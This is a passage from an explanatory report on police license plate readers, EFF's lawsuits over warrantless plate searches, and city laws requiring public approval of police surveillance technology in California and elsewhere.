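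These figures show that officers use the cameras often and that some searches produce useful leads. They do not show how many of the 58 people police would have arrested without the cameras. The robbery figure suggests more strongly that the cameras help, but it could rise for other reasons. If a city solves 34 of 100 robberies one year and 34 of 70 the next, its rate rises from 34% to 49% even though its detectives solved no more robberies.

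A comparison with similar cities that installed no cameras in those years would be much better evidence. Departments could help settle the dispute over retention by reporting how old the plate records were in the cases they solved. SB 1013 would have made that easier to work out by requiring a case number for each search.

The readers also make mistakes. A Los Angeles police audit released in July 2026 found that Flock cameras were wrong about one in three vehicles they flagged as stolen, the Piedmont Exedra reported. That figure is a share of the alerts, not of all plates read. As with live face recognition in a crowd, even a low error rate can produce a large share of false alerts. A false alert can be dangerous for the driver. Sheriff's deputies held the privacy advocate Brian Hofer at gunpoint after a reader wrongly flagged his car as stolen.

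Berkeley's count of arrests and the Los Angeles audit measure different things, and neither refutes the other. Officers could prevent many of the mistaken stops, and still make the valid ones, by confirming the plate and the theft report before stopping a car. These checks would not address EFF's main complaint, which is about the drivers whom the cameras record correctly.

### SIREN v. San Jose

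In November 2025, EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sued San Jose on behalf of two nonprofits, the immigrant rights group SIREN and the California branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR). San Jose had at least 474 plate readers, three times as many as in 2023. The city's readers made over 361 million scans in 2024, and about one in 390 matched a hot list.

According to EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Demurrer* (2026), San Jose officers searched the database 261,711 times between June 2024 and June 2025, or about 692 times a day. Searches by other California agencies brought the total to 3.9 million. None of these searches required a warrant.

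The suit seeks less than EFF wants as a matter of policy. In it, EFF accepts that San Jose may collect and store the records, and challenges only searching them without a warrant. EFF argues that each of these searches violates the California Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and separately guarantees a right to privacy.

The main precedent is Carpenter v. United States, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for a person's past phone location records. The Court reasoned that such records are detailed, are cheap to obtain, cover nearly everyone, and let police look back at movements nobody was watching at the time. EFF argues that all of this is true of San Jose's plate data. A plate reader can place a car more precisely than the phone records in Carpenter, which were accurate only to between an eighth of a mile and four miles.

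San Jose replied that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. The city's *Reply to Opposition to Demurrer to Plaintiffs' Complaint* (2026) points out that California law requires plates to be clearly visible. The city also relied on People v. Cartwright, a 2024 case in which a state appeals court refused to extend Carpenter to cameras that record public movements. EFF answered that Cartwright involved a few ordinary security cameras, which could not produce a searchable history of everyone's travel.

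EFF has the stronger argument about Cartwright, but the comparison with phones is imperfect. The phone records in Carpenter averaged 101 locations a day, while a driver might pass only a few plate readers. A phone also goes into the house or clinic with its owner, while a car stays outside. Still, a few sightings outside the same clinic can reveal a lot, and EFF's best answer is a Baltimore case in which a federal appeals court held in 2021 that aerial photography of the city was a search, even though the planes flew only in daylight and often captured only parts of a journey.

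San Jose was also an unusually good target because, as EFF noted, few California agencies had nearly 500 cameras or kept their data for a full year. The city had paid Flock an extra $300 per camera for the longer storage, according to Reason's *San Jose's Creepy and Deeply Intrusive ALPR Camera System Is Unconstitutional* (2026). On March 10, 2026, the city council voted unanimously to cut retention to 30 days.

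That change removed more than nine-tenths of the history an officer could search. Jeffrey Wang, a lawyer at CAIR, said it did not fix the constitutional problem, because police could still look up where someone had been without asking a judge. The change probably still made the case harder to win, although the police in Carpenter had needed a warrant for even seven days of records.

Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj of Santa Clara County Superior Court dismissed the suit on October 2, 2026. *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026) reports that he followed an earlier appeals court decision that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and decides whether the law gives them a case, so the ruling did not depend on any doubt about how much the cameras record.

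Nishar and Crocker (2026) said in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that the decision was legally wrong and that EFF would appeal. Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026) reported on November 25 that the groups were appealing, but gave no filing date. EFF should have a better chance on appeal, because California trial judges must follow published appeals court decisions, while a higher court has more freedom to reconsider them.

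San Jose also faces a federal lawsuit, Tan v. City of San Jose, in which the Institute for Justice represents three residents. They want a court to make police delete plate data after 24 hours, or block access to it, unless officers have a warrant or a recognized exception applies.

### Other courts disagree

The federal ruling in the title of Nishar and Crocker's post is almost certainly Judge Sara Hill's, issued in Oklahoma on October 1, the day before El-Hajj's. A Tulsa County deputy had noticed Melisa Kyle's car partly because of its California plate. He searched Flock's national database and found 50 sightings of the car in several states over a month, then searched the car and found methamphetamine. Hill threw out the evidence and called the Flock search "indiscriminate mass surveillance," according to Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s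 digital evidence*.

Hill relied heavily on Chatrie v. United States, a June 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment limits police searches of phone location histories kept by technology companies. She accepted that plate readers reveal less than phones do, but noted that phone owners also move around in public, where anyone can see them.

Hill's decision does not bind other courts, and most judges have ruled the other way. In a case from Norfolk, Virginia, now on appeal, a federal judge found that fixed cameras do not capture all of a driver's movements. Constantin (2026) reported in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* that Flock expects a higher court to overturn Hill's decision.

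A federal appeals court in the Midwest may soon have to choose between these views. In United States v. Sturdivant, police investigating a series of robberies around Cleveland knew the make, model and color of the robber's car but not its plate. They searched two databases for matching cars and found one that had been near several of the robberies. EFF and the ACLU filed a brief on November 9 arguing that police needed a warrant (Crocker, 2026, *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*).

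Sturdivant is a harder case for EFF than Kyle's. The Oklahoma deputy was curious about an out-of-state car, whereas the Cleveland police were investigating specific violent crimes and had a description. The police might have persuaded a judge to approve a search limited to the times and places of the robberies. If so, a warrant requirement would have delayed them somewhat, but they would still have obtained the evidence.

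EFF is also trying to protect people's right to sue under SB 34. Guillermo Mata brought a proposed class action against Digital Recognition Network, which collects license plate data. A California appeals court refused to revive the suit, holding that Mata could not rely on a "subjective belief" that the company had invaded his privacy, according to Law360's *Data Capture Alone Doesn't Violate Calif. License Plate Law*. FindLaw noted that Mata had not alleged that anyone had looked up or misused his records.

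On September 10, 2026, EFF and two ACLU affiliates asked the California Supreme Court to take the case. King (2026), in *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*, explains their argument that the appeals court wrongly added a requirement of "actual harm," because mass collection is itself the harm the law was meant to prevent. Drivers rarely find out who has searched for their plates, so few could prove the kind of harm the court requires. If the decision stands, enforcement of SB 34 will depend even more on the Attorney General.

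## City laws that require public approval of police surveillance

Community Control of Police Surveillance (CCOPS) laws require public approval for all types of police surveillance technology, including tools not yet invented, but do not prohibit any of them. A state bill on plate readers or a ban on face recognition covers only that one technology.

### From a California guide to a national campaign

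ACLU of California's *Making Smart Decisions About Surveillance* (2014) included a complete model ordinance for cities and counties to copy. Its press release, *ACLU launches CA campaign to curb surveillance*, reported that local governments in the state had spent more than $60 million on surveillance technology. Only five of the 90 communities the ACLU studied had held a public debate each time they introduced a new tool.

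Nicole Ozer, who became EFF's executive director in June 2026, ran the technology program at the ACLU of Northern California at the time. EFF says she "created" the model law. The guide lists seven authors, including Ozer, and she signed the foreword with Peter Bibring, the ACLU's police practices director. She seems to have led the work and written the model with colleagues. The idea also had precedents, including a 2013 Seattle law that required council approval for some surveillance equipment.

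Santa Clara County passed the first ordinance based on the model in 2016, after a campaign by EFF, the ACLU, CAIR, the local group Oakland Privacy and others. The national ACLU launched its own model bill and the CCOPS name the same year. EFF has since helped local groups pass these laws, sued to enforce them, and compared the first 18 to advise cities on what to copy.

### How a proposal moves through the process

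Under the 2014 model, a police department that wants a federal grant to buy license plate readers, for example, needs the council's approval before it applies. Ozer had complained that federal money let police bypass their councils, and a council may find it hard to turn down equipment that someone else has already paid for.

The department first writes an impact report that explains how the cameras work, where they might go, how much crime those places have, what the system will cost each year, and how it could affect civil liberties. The department also drafts a use policy for the cameras. It submits both documents at least 45 days before the hearing, and the council publishes them at least 30 days before the hearing.

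At the hearing, residents can speak for or against the cameras. The council may approve them only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the proposal will protect civil rights. It can also ask for a stricter use policy.

The council's approval covers only what the department asked for. Police need another vote to use the cameras for a new purpose, put them somewhere the council has not approved, or sign an agreement to share the data. Each year they must report how they used the cameras, who received the data, what complaints came in, and whether anyone broke the policy. The council then decides again whether the benefits outweigh the costs. If not, it must order changes or shut the system down.

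Anyone can sue over a violation, without having to show that a camera recorded them. A judge can order the city to comply, and if the city loses, it pays the plaintiff's legal fees. The model also makes a willful violation a crime, punishable by up to six months in jail.

### What EFF wants in these laws

EFF considers several features essential, and most of them are in the 2014 model. It wants the law to cover equipment that police already own, give residents ample notice, and make the council review its approvals every year. It also wants a strict test for approval, and praises Oakland's, which requires the council to find that no alternative would do the job for less money or with less harm to civil liberties.

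The main addition is an expert commission to advise the council. Few council members know enough to question a vendor's claims or notice that a use policy leaves out data sharing. The commission can spend several meetings on one tool and send a weak report back before the council sees it, but the council can ignore its advice.

EFF also wants tight limits on emergency use, because police could otherwise avoid the vote by declaring an emergency. It prefers San Francisco's definition of an emergency, an imminent danger of death or serious injury, to definitions that include property damage, because police could invoke those at almost any large protest. EFF's preferred time limit is the one in Yellow Springs, Ohio, where police must stop emergency use after four days.

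EFF opposes clauses in these laws that let a city avoid a lawsuit by fixing a violation after someone complains, since an agency could then ignore the law until it got caught. Many cities have such a clause. DeGroff and Fox Cahn (2021) found in *New CCOPS on the Beat* that 10 of the 15 local governments with general surveillance ordinances let residents sue, but typically only after giving the government notice and time to comply.

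Even under a well-written law, a city council can approve police surveillance technology. EFF thinks councils should often refuse, and it supports bans on tools such as face recognition, which it considers too dangerous for police to use under any policy. A ban also means residents don't have to win the same argument each time police submit a new proposal. The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) Model Bill* (2021) offers a face recognition ban as an optional addition.

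### Oakland

Oakland's law grew out of a fight over the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub at the city's port. In 2013 the city tried to expand it into a citywide network with little public discussion. Residents protested, and the city confined the center to the port. A committee the council had appointed to write safeguards then recommended an ordinance like the ACLU's, and the city set up a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission.

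The council passed the ordinance in 2018. Police must now take each proposal to the commission and then to the council. The commission's members are volunteers with a demonstrated interest in privacy. In its early years the commission often pushed back, rejecting reports that lacked detail and debating the police drone policy at three meetings. In December 2020 the council approved the drones, but only models limited to the permitted uses, and barred police from spending city money on them. At the same meeting it banned police from using biometric surveillance and predictive policing software, which is meant to forecast crime.

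The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission does not oppose every surveillance tool. According to its draft minutes (2026), a commissioner moved in April 2026 to recommend a tool that shows police details of a person's communications but not their content. The motion included a finding that the tool's benefits outweighed its costs.

The commission's hardest test was a $2.25 million contract with Flock for about 290 plate readers, new cameras that can turn and zoom, and a way to connect private cameras to the system. It voted 4 to 2 against the contract in October 2025, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). Two commissioners resigned the next month, frustrated that elected officials kept overriding their concerns. One of them sued the police department, alleging that it had shared plate data with federal authorities.

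A council committee deadlocked 2 to 2 on the contract, but the full council approved it 7 to 1 in December. The council added conditions, including independent audits every three months and a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, according to Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal*. The commission's objections probably helped produce these conditions.

Eight months later, the city still had not signed the contract. In an interview for Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), the writer of the local newsletter Oakland Observer said nobody seemed to know why. He guessed that police were still using the cameras through an older agreement with the California Highway Patrol. Without a new contract, the city could not add the cameras that police had called necessary.

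The ordinance has at least made the scale of the system public. The police department's annual report shows about 638 million license plate captures in 2025, or roughly 1.7 million a day.

### San Francisco

San Francisco passed its ordinance in 2019 and became the first American city to ban police face recognition. The rest of the law follows the usual procedure, but the reviewing body, the Committee on Information Technology, is quite different from Oakland's. Of its 15 members, 13 are city leaders, mostly department heads, and two are members of the public. EFF does not say which model is better. Department heads have more staff and expertise, but they may hesitate to turn down a colleague.

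The first major dispute came in 2020, when police used a business district's private camera network to watch protests after George Floyd's murder without asking the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, for approval. EFF and the ACLU sued on behalf of three protesters, including Nathan Sheard, the EFF organizer who had testified for the body-camera moratorium. A trial judge ruled for the city in 2022 because police had already used the network on one day in 2019, and the law gave them time to seek approval for existing tools.

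Officers also tried to get around the face recognition ban. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches since the ban took effect, none of which produced a match. A ban on one department's software is hard to enforce when a neighboring agency has the same software and will run searches on request.

In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which EFF had campaigned against. Mayor London Breed had put it on the ballot to free police from what she considered excessive paperwork. Police may now use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before submitting a use policy, and they can keep using it afterward unless the Board of Supervisors passes an ordinance to stop them.

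The 2019 law barred police from using a tool unless the supervisors approved it, whereas Proposition E lets police keep using a tool unless the supervisors act. By the time of any vote, police may have a year of success stories and officers who rely on the tool.

San Francisco's ordinance remains in this weaker form, and the city still has plate readers. Its Flock contract comes up for renewal in February 2027, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026).

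### Attempts at a statewide rule

State Senator Jerry Hill tried twice to extend the procedure to all of California. His S.B. 21 in 2017 and S.B. 1186 in 2018 would have required police and sheriffs to get their surveillance use policies approved at a public meeting. Both bills died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

California has two narrower rules. S.B. 34, the plate reader law, requires an agency to hear public comment before it starts a program, but does not require a vote. A.B. 481, passed in 2021, requires police to get their governing body's approval for a policy on military equipment, which includes drones, and the governing body must review that policy every year.

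In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors approved an equipment policy that let police use robots to kill in extreme situations, in a public vote required by A.B. 481. They reversed themselves a week later, after protests. Few residents would have known about the policy without the required vote.

### How many places have these laws, and whether they work

EFF says the ACLU model inspired 25 laws that protect more than 17 million people. The population figure is somewhat misleading if it includes New York City, whose law makes police publish their policies and accept comments but does not let the city council veto a tool. HKS Spotlight's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)* included New York in an earlier count of 16.2 million people in 19 cities, and the city accounts for more than eight million of them.

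There is little systematic evidence on how often councils reject police requests for surveillance technology. DeGroff and Fox Cahn compared the text of the laws and read early reports and meeting minutes for a study published by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group. By the end of 2020, Oakland had approved the use of seven technologies, and the board of BART, the Bay Area's rail system, had approved every proposal described in the study. DeGroff and Fox Cahn do not calculate a refusal rate, and such a rate would miss requests that police changed or never made because they expected a refusal.

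Compliance varied widely. Cambridge, Massachusetts, published a 62-page report on more than 40 technologies, 26 of which its police used. Council members then asked for more data on ShotSpotter, a microphone system that detects gunfire, including how many arrests it had led to. Other places made documents hard to find or filled them with boilerplate. The study is from early 2021, when many of the laws were new, so it provides little evidence of whether local governments have kept up their reporting.

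In *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, the law professor Vincent Southerland studied a handful of cities with community advisory bodies, using public records, news reports and conversations with people who carry out the laws. He found "scant evidence" that the laws had been central to stopping police technologies, apart from bans on specific tools. That supports EFF's view that cities need bans as well as a public approval process.

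Southerland also takes seriously a deeper objection from groups that want to abolish police surveillance, such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. They argue that a public process can legitimize surveillance, because once a council has approved a tool, police can answer any complaint by saying that the community already reviewed it.

Oakland's vote for Flock fits that description fairly well. Southerland accepts the criticism but still thinks the laws are worth having, because organizers can use the disclosures and hearings to build opposition. He would also strengthen the laws and give more power to the communities that police watch most. His reply is persuasive as long as somebody reads the reports and comes to the hearings. In a city without an active group like Oakland Privacy, the process may well become a formality.

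Police object that the process is slow and can deprive them of useful tools. Oakland police credited their cameras with helping to make arrests and pointed to a 42% fall in vehicle theft in 2025, according to Hoodline (2025). They also argued that cameras could make up for a shortage of officers. Vehicle theft was falling in much of the country at the time, so the cameras do not explain the whole decline, but a department that waits months for a tool may miss the chance to solve some cases.

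The delays are often modest. Berkeley's council considered a package of Flock contracts and new surveillance tools on March 24, 2026, postponed its decision, and scheduled another meeting for May 7 because the city's existing contract would expire in July. Police kept their existing plate readers in the meantime. The extra weeks also gave the city's Police Accountability Board time to draft a memo on flaws in the purchasing process and on competing vendors, according to Berkeley PAB (2026). In Oakland, the longest delay came after the council had given its approval.

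### The cancelled plate reader contracts

In 2026 cities began dropping plate readers in large numbers. Secure Justice, the Oakland group led by Brian Hofer, keeps a public tally of places that have ended, suspended or declined to renew agreements with Flock. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reported more than 90 in August and more than 200 since 2021, and TechSpot gives the group's figures as 90 and 214. The August count was four times July's. A CalMatters story in the Piedmont Exedra put the number at more than 200 in August alone, which appears to be a mistake.

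Most of these places acted without a CCOPS law. Only 25 places have such laws, so they could make up at most about one in eight of the 214, and the real share is smaller because San Francisco, for one, kept its cameras. Cambridge, which dropped Flock, is on DeGroff and Fox Cahn's list of places with surveillance ordinances. Austin, Denver, Eugene, El Paso, Redwood City and Campbell also dropped Flock and are not on the list. However, the list would miss any law passed after 2020.

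Councils can usually end a surveillance contract without a special law, by refusing to pay for it or letting it expire. EFF's *Procurement Power* (2025) called this the most effective anti-surveillance strategy of 2025, when at least 23 places ended or rejected Flock programs. Some councils also rejected replacements from other vendors. Albany, a small city next to Berkeley, let its Flock contract end in September 2026 and turned down a Motorola replacement with fewer cameras, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026).

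Public anger seems to have mattered more than procedure. The Record attributes the cancellations to protests and reports of police abuse, and some of the pressure came from Republicans. Florida barred plate readers from state highways, and Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras.

A decade ago, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras, and the backlash led it to pass a CCOPS law in 2022. The next year, the city's privacy board advised against Flock's plate readers, but the council approved them. On November 16, 2026, the council voted 7 to 0 to end the Flock contract. Several members had changed their minds around the time the city learned that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026).

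The cancellations are a somewhat unfair test of CCOPS laws, however, because Flock's cameras stand on public streets, cost cities money every year, and had become national news. A CCOPS law should matter more for a tool that few residents have heard of and that costs the city nothing, because the council may never consider it in an ordinary budget vote. In 2014, San Jose police got a drone with federal money and no public debate. They apologized and grounded it after the ACLU helped reveal that they had it.
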